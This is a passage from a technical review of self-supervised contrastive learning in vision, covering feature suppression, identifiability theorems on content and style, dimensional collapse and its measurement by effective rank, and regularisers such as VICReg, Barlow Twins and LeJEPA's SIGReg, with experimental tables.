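With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background's hue perfectly and nothing measurable about the object's class. Adding colour distortion raised class accuracy from chance to 100%. Colour distortion adds no information about class to the views, so the small crops must already have contained it. The failure to learn class from small crops alone was therefore feature suppression, and changing the augmentation removed it.

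The same comparison counts against the theorem as a description of real training. Neither cropping nor colour distortion changes an object's class, so class should be content in every row, and an optimal encoder should keep it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that the encoders trained on a single augmentation seem to have learned shortcuts. They point out that image-level augmentations can change several latents together, which may violate the third condition. Colour distortion also produces combinations of colours that no rendered scene contains, which may add other invariant features for the encoder to use.

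These explanations don't cover the runs that changed only the hues. Class, position, rotation and the spotlight's position were all content there, but rotation scored only 0.30, about the same as the 0.28 it scored in runs that varied it. One of the three position coordinates scored 0.15, which the researchers call inexplicable. An earlier layer, with 100 outputs, scored 0.88 for the same coordinate, so the last layer had discarded most of the information about it. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the output, which leaves seven usable dimensions for seven continuous content factors and the class. This shortage of dimensions may partly explain the low scores.

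The researchers also conclude that combining crops and colour distortion isolates class as the only content variable. The scores don't support so strong a claim, because the spotlight's position, which is independent of class, scored 0.93 with small crops and colour distortion.

### Content depends on the augmentations

In these theorems, the augmentations define what counts as content, regardless of what a person considers important in an image. If crops are the only augmentation, colour is content. In RandBit, SimCLR's augmentations leave the added bits unchanged, so the bits are content too. Training therefore rewards the encoder for learning the bits, and the engineer can prevent that by choosing augmentations that scramble them.

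This explains why the encoder learns the bits but not why it loses the objects. If object class is also content, block-identifiability requires the encoder to keep both. A defender of the augmentation view can reply that class isn't quite content, because a crop sometimes removes most of the object but always leaves the bits intact. Xue and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 is a similar result for linear encoders and a class feature that augmentation slightly alters.

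MultiDigits is harder for this reply to explain. A larger digit probably survives cropping more often, so its advantage under augmentation grows with its size. But the small digit had the same chance of surviving a crop in every version, so its invariance alone can't determine whether the encoder keeps it. The other features the views share also matter, as they did in Colorful-Moving-MNIST.

### Reconciling the theorem with Proposition 1

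Theorem 4.4 appears to contradict Proposition 1, which Robinson and colleagues published in the same year. Theorem 4.4 implies that every perfectly aligned and evenly spread encoder keeps all the content, but Proposition 1 implies that some of these encoders suppress a feature that augmentation doesn't change. The following reconciliation, which is not taken from either paper, compares the assumptions about the size of the output and the functions that the encoder can compute.

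In Proposition 1, the output is a sphere of the same dimension as a single feature, so one feature can fill it and leave no room for the others. In Theorem 4.4, the output has as many dimensions as all the content combined. Suppose colour and shape are independent numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. An encoder with one output can return colour alone and minimise the loss. With two outputs, a smooth encoder that uses only colour can at best trace a curve through the square of possible outputs, so its entropy is infinitely far below the maximum.

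The size of the output isn't enough by itself to prevent suppression, because Proposition 1 also allows encoders that aren't smooth. Such an encoder could split the decimal digits of colour between the two outputs, so that a colour of 0.5274… becomes (0.57…, 0.24…). Because colour is uniformly distributed, its digits are independent, and the two outputs fill the square evenly. This encoder is perfectly aligned and has the highest possible entropy, but it suppresses shape.

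| Encoders allowed | One output | Two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Some minimisers suppress shape | Every minimiser keeps colour and shape |
| Arbitrary | Some minimisers suppress shape | Some minimisers suppress shape |

The theorem therefore needs both assumptions, and real training doesn't clearly satisfy either. SimCLR's embedding has 128 dimensions, and nobody knows how many content variables a photograph has. If a photograph has more than the embedding can hold, the embedding must omit some of them, and Theorem 4.4 doesn't apply.

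The smoothness assumption is also doubtful. ResNets use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the functions they compute have sharp corners. Two such units are enough to compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 as shape goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as shape goes from 0.5 to 1. Its outputs are spread evenly, but it gives shapes 0.3 and 0.7 the same output. The proof relies on smoothness to rule out such folds.

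A ReLU network can't split digits exactly, but it could wind a very long curve through the square. InfoNCE compares a limited number of embeddings at a fixed temperature, so the gaps between the windings would hardly affect the loss. Simplicity bias would probably steer training away from such a complicated function, and so would help to preserve shape in this example.

In RandBit, by contrast, the competing feature consists of many independent bits, so an encoder can fill 30 dimensions by giving each bit its own output, without any complicated winding. The bits are also discrete, which puts them outside the theorem's assumptions. Simplicity bias and the loss then both allow the encoder to ignore the photograph, which may be why the effect is so severe.

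### Extensions and disputes

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended block-identifiability to pairs such as an image and its caption. The two halves of each pair come from different generating functions, and each has latents that the other lacks. They prove that contrastive learning can still recover the block of shared factors, even when the factors depend on each other, and they support this with simulations and a dataset of images and text. In image–caption training, the captions therefore help determine which factors are shared, as augmentations do in SimCLR. If captions never mention the background, an ideal encoder would drop it.

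More recent work aims to recover more than the block of content variables. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) uses data from several domains that share content but differ in style, and gives conditions for recovering both without assuming that the latents are statistically independent. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) examines when an encoder can separate the individual content variables. If the training data indicate only which views belong together, different mixtures of these variables can fit the data equally well, even when the variables are independent given the image. A low linear readout for one factor may therefore mean that the encoder has mixed it with others.

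In *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) reject the division into content and style. Augmentation often crops an image to just a few pixels, so they argue it is more realistic to assume that every latent changes, some much more than others. They propose a modified loss, AnInfoNCE, and prove that it can recover the latents in this setting, though they acknowledge that other mismatches between theory and practice remain.

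If augmentation changes every latent, even slightly, von Kügelgen and colleagues' content block is empty and their theorem no longer explains why SimCLR learns object class. The augmentation view then becomes the claim that the encoder favours whatever changes least. This fits RandBit, where the bits never change. It also resembles the view that training favours easy features, except that augmentation helps determine which features are easy. Strong augmentation can also reduce the number of dimensions that the embeddings fill.

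*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that an encoder can recover all the latents, including the distances between them, only if the augmentations meet a *diversity condition*. Starting from any image, augmentation must be able to reach every region of the latent space that the data occupy. The content–style model violates this condition because it holds some latents fixed.

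Their Theorem 4.5 proves that an encoder that distorts distances then has a lower InfoNCE loss than one that preserves them. Suppose the latents lie on a sphere and split into a fixed part $u$ and a varying part $v$. An encoder can lower the loss by shrinking $v$ slightly and rescaling the result to length 1. If $u$ and $v$ each contribute half of the squared length, and the two views' $v$ parts have an inner product of 0.3, the similarity of the views is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80. Shrinking $v$ by 10% raises it to about 0.82. For a small enough change, the drop in uniformity is negligible compared with the gain in similarity, so the total loss falls.

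This agrees in part with von Kügelgen and colleagues, who define the varying part as style and, in their theorem, count discarding it as success. The two groups disagree about whether a good representation should include style.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues, however, got less reassuring results in experiments with a three-coordinate latent space and five ways of generating data from it. When all three coordinates varied between views, a general-purpose network recovered them with a linear R² of at least 0.99. When one coordinate stayed fixed, R² was between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five processes. An encoder that kept only the fixed coordinate (the content) in linear form should score about a third, averaged over the three coordinates. Most of the networks therefore failed to preserve even the content in a form that a linear regression could use, although a nonlinear method might have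 recovered it.

Networks designed to invert the generating process reached at least 0.88 with the same loss and the same restricted views, so the difference came from the architecture.

On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a Vision Transformer and a plain network that treats the image as a flat list of numbers, all of similar size. The full set of augmentations gave the highest readout accuracy overall, although the plain network did almost as well with crops alone. The ResNet's lead over the plain network was moderate with all the augmentations and much larger without cropping. They present the experiment only as a check on the theory, because nobody knows the true latents of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Still, the results suggest that architecture matters more when the augmentations are poor, so neither can be judged without considering the other.

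## Dimensional collapse and its two causes

Augmentation and architecture also affect how much of the embedding space an encoder fills. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings fill only a lower-dimensional subspace. Jing and colleagues trace this to two mechanisms that can operate under the same InfoNCE loss. One depends on the augmentations and the other on how gradient descent trains networks with more than one layer. Collapse is easier to measure than feature suppression because measuring it requires no labels or knowledge of which features the data contain.

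### Measuring collapse

Suppose an encoder produces N embeddings $z_1, \ldots, z_N$ of d numbers each, with mean $\bar z$. Their covariance matrix is

$$C = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} z_i z_i^{\top}\Big) - \bar z\,\bar z^{\top}$$

The singular values of C are the variances of the embeddings along d perpendicular directions. The first direction has the most variance, the second has the most of what remains, and so on. The singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, are the covariance spectrum. For example, if three-dimensional embeddings all lie on a plane, the third value is zero.

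In a trained network, many values are tiny but not exactly zero, so the number of dimensions in use depends on where one draws the line. The effective rank avoids this choice. It divides the singular values by their sum, which gives fractions $p_k$, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank is d if all d values are equal, and 1 if only one is above zero. Normalised values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, so their effective rank is $e^{0.94}$, or about 2.6 of the 4 dimensions.

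Effective ranks from different papers are often not comparable, because some researchers use the singular values of the covariance matrix and others use those of the embedding matrix, whose rows are the embeddings. If the embeddings have a mean of zero, the singular values of the embedding matrix are proportional to the square roots of those of the covariance matrix, which makes the spectrum look flatter. If the four values above came from the covariance matrix, the embedding matrix would give an effective rank of about 3.6 for the same embeddings.

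### Collapse with and without negatives

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, identified dimensional collapse in training without negatives. They trained three versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 128-dimensional embeddings, using a loss that only brought the two views of each image together. The first version had nothing to prevent collapse. The second rescaled each coordinate to a variance of 1 across the batch, so the embeddings couldn't all land on one point. The third also removed the correlations between coordinates.

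| Constraint on the embedding | Readout accuracy (%) | Average standard deviation | Average strength of correlation | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Variance of 1 in each coordinate | 70.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| Coordinates also uncorrelated | 84.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 |

The first version collapsed completely. In the second, the coordinates were nearly identical apart from their signs, so the embeddings lay close to a single line in a 128-dimensional space. Removing the correlations raised accuracy by more than 13 points. With two-dimensional embeddings, where this kind of collapse can remove only one dimension, the same change raised accuracy by about 3 points, from 69.52% to 72.45%. The collapsed versions also had lower training losses, because two views are easier to match when their embeddings contain less information.

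Dimensional collapse can occur even when training uses negatives, which push different images apart. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with standard settings and computed the covariance spectrum of its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation images. Some of the singular values dropped to zero. Embeddings spread evenly over the sphere would have 128 equal values, so the network's embeddings were far from the uniformity that the loss encourages.

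*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) compares effective rank during training across methods, averaging over five runs of each. Without negatives or any other safeguard, the embeddings stayed low-rank throughout. Contrastive runs started at a higher rank, but their rank did not stabilize.

### Augmentation that varies more than the data

To explain the first mechanism, Jing and colleagues analyse an encoder with a single layer of weights, $z = Wx$, and an augmentation that adds random noise to the input. They leave out the step that rescales embeddings to length 1, and InfoNCE measures similarity by distance. They treat gradient descent as a continuous process with infinitely small steps. The weights then change at the rate

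$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

The two matrices are weighted covariances of the data and the augmentation:

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^{\top}, \qquad \hat\Sigma_1 = \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^{\top}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are two views of one input, and $x_j$ is a view of another. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability the model assigns to negative $j$ for anchor $i$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ is the probability it assigns to the positive.

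The negatives push different inputs apart, which strengthens the weights on directions in which inputs differ and produces $\hat\Sigma_0$. The positives pull two views of an input together, which weakens the weights on directions in which the views differ and produces $\hat\Sigma_1$. A weight grows or shrinks depending on which effect is larger in its direction.

Suppose that in one direction the data variance is 1 and the augmentation variance is 2, both measured by these weighted squared differences. Then X is −1 in that direction and the weight follows

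$$w(t) = w(0)\,e^{-t}$$

After five units of time, the weight has fallen below 1% of its starting value. If the augmentation variance is 0.5 instead, X is 0.5 and the weight grows about twelvefold in the same time. Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with inputs of 16 numbers and noise in eight of them. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of the weight matrix vanished, and the embeddings lost the corresponding dimensions.

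In the linear model, a direction survives if the data vary more along it than the augmentation does. Augmentation therefore has a milder effect than in von Kügelgen and colleagues' Theorem 4.4, where an optimal encoder drops any latent that augmentation changes, however slightly. The linear result is more realistic if, as Rusak and colleagues argue, augmentation changes every latent to some degree.

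The proof holds X fixed, although X changes during training. For each anchor, the probabilities of the negatives sum to $1-\alpha_{ii}$, so both covariance matrices tend to shrink as the encoder gets better at picking the positive. The decay therefore slows and could stop before the weight reaches zero. The proof also covers only linear networks. Jing and colleagues expect strong augmentation to cause collapse in nonlinear networks too, but what counts as strong would then depend on the network's capacity and on more than the variances.

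This mechanism can explain why an encoder loses colour when colour distortion is strong, which is usually what the engineer wants. It doesn't explain the loss of the small digit in MultiDigits, because augmentation affected that digit equally in every version.

### Small directions left behind

If the data vary more than the augmentation in every direction, a one-layer linear encoder preserves all of those directions. Adding a second linear layer, so that $z = W_2W_1x$, doesn't change which functions the encoder can compute, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. But it changes how gradient descent learns them, and Jing and colleagues show that this can cause collapse even without strong augmentation.

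Each weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, along perpendicular directions. During training the two layers align, so the output direction stretched most by the first layer becomes the input direction stretched most by the second, and likewise for the rest. They align because the difference $W_1W_1^{\top} - W_2^{\top}W_2$ stays constant and becomes negligible by comparison once the weights have grown large.

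After alignment, each pair of singular values grows independently of the other pairs. For one pair,

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = a\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = a\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

where a is the size of X in that direction. If the two layers start with equal values, both equations become

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = a\,\sigma^3$$

In a one-layer network the growth rate is proportional to σ, so all directions with the same a grow by the same factor. In a two-layer network it is proportional to the cube of σ. If X is fixed, the solution is

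$$\frac{1}{\sigma(0)^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma(t)^2} = 2at$$

and σ grows without limit as t approaches $1/(2a\,\sigma(0)^2)$. Halving the starting value therefore quadruples the time needed.

For example, let a = 1 and suppose the values for two directions start at 0.1 and 0.05. When the larger value reaches 1, the smaller one has reached 0.5 in a one-layer network but only 0.058 in a two-layer network. If the inputs vary equally in both directions, the variance of the embeddings is then four times as large in one direction as in the other in the one-layer network, and about 90,000 times as large in the two-layer network.

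In real training, X shrinks as the encoder improves, so growth slows in every direction, including those that have barely started to grow. The singular values of these directions stay small but above zero, which lowers the effective rank but not the exact rank.

More layers make the differences larger. By the same reasoning, the growth rate in a three-layer network is proportional to the fifth power of σ, and halving the starting value makes the wait sixteen times as long. In simulations by Jing and colleagues, networks with more layers had more collapsed dimensions, and the result was similar with ReLU units between the layers.

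Their proof of alignment has a gap. They conclude that the weights grow without limit because the weights never stop growing, but this doesn't follow if the growth rate falls towards zero. The gap probably matters little in practice, because the constant difference between the layers is small if training starts from small weights, and the layers did align in the simulations.

Both *a* and the starting values affect which directions the encoder loses. Doubling *a* halves the waiting time, so this mechanism favours features with high variance, much as Xue and colleagues' minimum-norm solution does. When the variances are similar, the outcome depends on the random starting weights, and the encoder may lose different directions in different runs.

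The evidence for both mechanisms comes from proofs and small simulations, so it doesn't establish which of them caused the dimensional collapse in the ImageNet model. That model also rescaled its embeddings to length 1, a step the proofs leave out.

### What the projection head does

The collapsed dimensions in that SimCLR model were in the embedding, which engineers discard along with the projection head. To test whether the representation also collapses, Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without a head and compared the spectra of the 2,048-dimensional representations. The representation collapsed only without a head. The head therefore seems to protect the representation by separating it from the layer the loss acts on.

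For a linear head, their theory suggests that the encoder's last layer can align with the head. Any rotation by the head is then redundant, and only the head's singular values matter. A diagonal head, which only rescales each coordinate, should therefore work as well as a full matrix. Gradient descent also pushes the head towards low rank, so an engineer could fix it at low rank from the start.

DirectCLR applies both ideas. It has no trainable head and computes InfoNCE on only the first $d_0$ of the representation's 2,048 numbers. The table compares ImageNet readouts from the full representation after 100 epochs of training.

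| Between the representation and the loss | Readout accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No head | 51.5 |
| Trained head that can only rotate | 52.2 |
| Trained diagonal head | 60.2 |
| Trained linear head | 61.1 |
| Fixed low-rank head | 62.3 |
| DirectCLR | 62.7 |
| Trained nonlinear head with two layers | 66.5 |

The linear results fit the theory well. A head that only rotates is barely better than no head, a diagonal head comes within a point of a full linear one, and fixing the head at low rank does not lower accuracy. DirectCLR's 1.6-point lead over the trained linear head is less persuasive, because Jing and colleagues chose $d_0$ by its effect on the same ImageNet accuracy.

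DirectCLR's loss depends directly on only some dimensions of the representation, but the others are useful too. A readout from the chosen dimensions alone reaches just 47.9% accuracy. The others become useful because the last block of the ResNet adds its input to its output. Gradients from the chosen dimensions pass back through the block's convolutions to every channel of its input, and the addition carries that input into the whole representation. The chosen dimensions have to stay fixed during training. When the researchers picked a new random set at every step, accuracy fell to 43.0%, lower than with no projection head at all.

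SimCLR with its usual nonlinear head still scores 3.8 points higher than DirectCLR. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't fully explain why a nonlinear head prevents collapse in the representation. They add that DirectCLR depends on the same effect, because the last block of its encoder acts as a nonlinear head.

### How well rank predicts accuracy

If collapse wastes capacity, a higher effective rank should go with better performance on later tasks. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *RankMe* on 110 ResNet-50 encoders trained with five methods, including SimCLR. Their measure, also called RankMe, is the effective rank of the embedding matrix, estimated from 25,600 images. They compared it with readout accuracy on ImageNet and ten other datasets.

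Garrido and colleagues start from the fact that a linear classifier can't increase the rank of its input. If the embeddings span fewer dimensions than there are classes, the classifier may be unable to fit all the labels. The best possible accuracy on the training data therefore rises with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes. This argument covers only the embeddings of the training images. To extend it to the representation and to new images, they rely on correlations in their experiments.

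Within each method, accuracy generally rose with RankMe. RankMe was also useful for choosing settings without labels. Choosing the SimCLR temperature with the highest RankMe gave an ImageNet readout accuracy of 56.5% from the embedding, compared with 56.9% for the temperature chosen using labels. On the other datasets, the RankMe choice was better on average, at 56.4% against 54.7%.

Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. For example, among encoders trained with VICReg, a method that penalises correlated coordinates, the one with the highest rank did not perform best on a dataset of car models. They also warn against using RankMe to compare different training methods, because factors other than rank affect accuracy.

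Later researchers made such comparisons anyway, since people choosing among published models need them. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) evaluated 260 vision models with different architectures and training methods, including some trained with labels. They computed RankMe on the representation because published models usually come without their projection heads.

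They also measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the representations lie. Points around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because an angle is enough to locate each one, but an effective rank of 2. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and linear readout accuracy, where 1 means the models have the same order on both and −1 means the order is reversed.

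| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by the size of the representation | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

RankMe is a weak to moderate predictor here, and the correlation disappears or reverses when RankMe is divided by the size of the representation. This suggests that RankMe partly reflects the size of the representation. Another reason for its weakness, according to Arputharaj and colleagues, is that effective rank counts every high-variance direction, including those that carry no information about the classes. These results make RankMe a poor guide for choosing among unrelated models, but they don't contradict the original claim, which was about different runs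 of one method.

Intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy much better than RankMe on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Flowers-102, about equally well on Food-101, and worse on Places-365 and EuroSAT. On all six datasets, models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) used a different estimator and found a stronger relationship, with a correlation of about −0.8 on each of four datasets across 33 self-supervised models. Representations can have low intrinsic dimension and high effective rank if they lie on a simple surface that curves through many dimensions. But low intrinsic dimension isn't always a sign of quality, because a completely collapsed encoder has an intrinsic dimension of zero.

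Neither RankMe nor intrinsic dimension is consistently better for choosing training settings. In the comparison by Mordacq and colleagues, selecting by RankMe led to the best of the VICReg models, with an ImageNet accuracy of 69.1%, while selecting by intrinsic dimension led to one with 65.5%. For I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image, selecting by intrinsic dimension led to a model with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for RankMe.

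The evidence from speech models is also promising but inconclusive. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) reports positive correlations between effective rank and performance on four tasks, using different layers and training stages of the speech model HuBERT. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) objects that earlier work didn't compare rank with the training loss, so it is unclear which is the better indicator.

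Correlations across models can't isolate the effect of rank, because the models also differ in other ways. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, come closer to a direct test. They changed SimCLR so that the encoder outputs a distribution of embeddings for each image, and added a term that pulls these distributions towards an even spread over the sphere. On CIFAR-100, this nearly doubled the number of dominant directions in the covariance spectrum, and readout accuracy rose from 49.56% to 54.58%. Accuracy also rose on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, but fell slightly on Tiny-ImageNet, from 38.95% to 37.70%, and on STL-10. They report spectra only for the two CIFAR datasets, so it is unclear whether the added term failed to flatten the spectrum where accuracy fell, or flattened it without improving accuracy. The gains are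 also hard to attribute to rank alone, because training on randomly sampled embeddings changes more than the spectrum.

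## Whether preventing collapse prevents suppression

Jeong and colleagues' change to SimCLR spread the embeddings over more dimensions and often improved the readout. If dimensional collapse and feature suppression were the same failure, any loss that kept every dimension in use would also preserve the harder features.

Collapse and suppression are linked. In Jing and colleagues' two-layer network, directions with low variance or small starting weights barely grow, so a harder feature that lies along one of them is lost too. A linear regression can recover each of n uncorrelated features exactly only if the embeddings vary in at least n dimensions, so ten dimensions are too few for twenty such features to be recovered this way.

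But an embedding can also fill n dimensions with n different functions of a single feature. Suppose each image has a hue, given by an angle θ on the colour wheel, and one of two shapes, s = −1 or s = 1. All hues and both shapes are equally common, the two features are independent, and augmentation changes neither. Here are three encoders with four outputs each.

| Encoder | Outputs | Effective rank | Shape readout (%) |
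|---|---|---|---|
| Hue only | $\sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta$ | 4 | 50 |
| Both features, low rank | $\sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ s,\ 0$ | 3 | 100 |
| Both features, full rank | $\sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ s,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta$ | 4 | 100 |

The hue-only encoder suppresses shape even though it hasn't collapsed. Its four outputs are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The low-rank encoder has partly collapsed, since it leaves a dimension empty, but it doesn't suppress any features.

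With faster waves, up to cos 64θ and sin 64θ, hue alone could fill 128 dimensions. This works only if augmentation leaves hue almost exactly unchanged, since a five-degree change in hue would shift the phase of the fastest wave by 320 degrees, and the two views would no longer match. RandBit's added bits meet this condition because they are identical in both views.

### Keeping dimensions in use without negatives

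Barlow Twins, introduced by Zbontar and colleagues in 2021, computes the correlation $R_{jk}$ across a batch between output j for one view and output k for the other. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_j (1-R_{jj})^2+\lambda\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j}R_{jk}^2$$

The first term makes each output agree between views, and the second removes correlations between different outputs. A constant output can't have a correlation of 1 with anything, so complete collapse doesn't minimise this loss. Dimensional collapse doesn't either, because outputs confined to a subspace are correlated. The hue-only encoder does minimise it, because correlation measures only linear dependence and the four waves it outputs are uncorrelated.

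VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation), also from 2021, has separate terms for the same aims:

$$\mathcal{L}=a\,\overline{\|z-z'\|^2}+\frac{b}{d}\sum_{j}\max\!\Big(0,\ \gamma-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\Big)+\frac{c}{d}\sum_{j\neq k}C_{jk}^2$$

Here z and z′ are the embeddings of two views, the bar is an average over the batch, C is the covariance matrix, and ε is a small constant. The last two terms apply to each view. The variance term is positive whenever an output's standard deviation falls below γ (usually 1), and the covariance term is positive whenever two outputs are correlated.

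In the example, VICReg's loss is essentially zero for both full-rank encoders, so minimizing it doesn't favor keeping shape. The low-rank encoder keeps both features but has a penalty of b/4 for its empty output. Its loss is therefore higher than that of a full-rank encoder that has lost shape.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, aimed for a stronger guarantee. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting the embedding of one view from the embedding of another. LeJEPA adds a regulariser called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with equal variance in every direction. For each view in a batch of n images, SIGReg takes three steps:

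1. It draws M random directions $a_1,\ldots,a_M$ and projects every embedding onto each of them.
2. For each direction it computes the empirical characteristic function, $\hat\varphi_m(t)=\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}e^{\mathrm{i}t\,a_m^{\top}z_l}$, which describes the distribution of the projected values.
3. It compares this function with that of a standard Gaussian:

$$\text{SIGReg}=\frac{n}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\int w(t)\,\big|\hat\varphi_m(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,dt$$

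The weight w(t) keeps the integral finite. If the projections in every direction are standard Gaussians, the embeddings must follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution. With unlimited data and directions, SIGReg would therefore rule out both kinds of collapse and the hue-only encoder, whose embeddings lie on a closed curve.

Balestriero and LeCun justify the Gaussian target by proving that it minimises the worst-case error over later tasks. Their proofs compare distributions of embeddings, so they do little to show which features the embeddings should contain. If 128 independent Gaussian variables in the background survive augmentation, an encoder can copy them, satisfy SIGReg perfectly and ignore the foreground object. LeJEPA nevertheless reached 79% readout accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary augmentations, so its target is compatible with learning object class.

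### How much collapse SIGReg detects

In practice, SIGReg is computed on one batch at a time, which weakens even its guarantee against collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) confined batches of 256 embeddings, each 64-dimensional, to a subspace and used gradient descent to minimize SIGReg. They then tested the batches against a SIGReg threshold that 95% of true Gaussian batches pass. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

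They explain this by comparing two variances. If embeddings fill r of d dimensions equally, with the same total variance as the target, the variance of their projections differs between directions. The size of that difference, itself measured as a variance, is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

Even for a true Gaussian, variances estimated from n images fluctuate by about 2/n. With r = 48 and d = 64, the variation due to the collapse is 0.010. With 256 images, the sampling variation is 0.008, so the collapse is hard to tell from chance. With 1,024 images, the sampling variation falls to 0.002, and the test correctly rejects the collapsed batches. Increasing the number of directions, M, doesn't help, because neither quantity depends on it.

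These batches are a worst case, since no encoder produced them. But Das and Chaudhari also found that real LeJEPA embeddings had an effective dimensionality far below d throughout training. They replaced SIGReg with penalties on the embeddings' lengths and on the angles between them. The angle penalty rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted. Using both penalties raised readout accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 78.9% to 81.0%. The gain supports the idea that collapse wastes capacity, but an average over 100 classes doesn't show whether the encoder recovered any suppressed feature.

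### RandBit without negatives

Four years before LeJEPA, Chen and colleagues tried a loss much like SIGReg, a sliced Wasserstein loss with a Gaussian target that also works on random projections. It failed on RandBit, as InfoNCE did. A random projection of many independent bits is already close to Gaussian, so a loss of this kind does little to make the encoder learn features of the photograph.

BYOL instead avoids collapse by training a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Yet it too suppressed features in Li and colleagues' tests and in preliminary RandBit runs by Chen and colleagues, who report no accuracies for those runs. Chen and colleagues expected SwAV, which learns by assigning images to clusters, to do the same because the random bits would allow perfect clustering.

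### Fixed noise and a moving dot

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) constructs an encoder that avoids collapse while ignoring everything of interest. In its example, the background of each video is random noise that stays fixed within the video and differs between videos, and the encoder copies d independent noise values from each frame.

An encoder that outputs only the noise has zero prediction error, because the next frame contains the same noise. If the noise is strong enough, every output has the required variance. The noise values are independent, so the outputs are uncorrelated apart from small chance correlations in a finite batch. All three VICReg terms are therefore at their minimum, even though the outputs don't encode the position of any object in the video. Gaussian noise would also satisfy Barlow Twins and SIGReg. If the noise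 vectors were rescaled to length 1, they would be uniformly distributed on the sphere and so minimise InfoNCE too.

To see whether training leads to such a solution, they made videos of 17 frames in which a dot moves around a square. The encoder turns each frame of 28 × 28 pixels into 512 numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for the later frames from the first frame and the dot's movements. They trained on a million videos with either the VICReg or the SimCLR loss, without augmentation, and used a linear readout to recover the dot's position. The background was either pixel noise or a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either stayed fixed or changed at every frame.

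Both methods found the dot when there was no background and when the background kept changing. Both failed when a sufficiently bright background stayed fixed, even after a search over 100 settings for each type and brightness of noise. Training does not push the encoder to keep a changing background, because it is useless for prediction, but a fixed background is perfectly predictable.

A related experiment used no noise and showed three dots in separate colour channels. The network was given the movements of one dot, a second moved unpredictably, and the third stayed still. The table gives the root-mean-square error in each dot's position as a fraction of the square's side.

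| Method | Dot with known movements | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

VICReg located the stationary dot but did worse than an untrained network at locating the dot with known movements. Since 512 numbers leave ample room for six coordinates, this is strong evidence of suppression.

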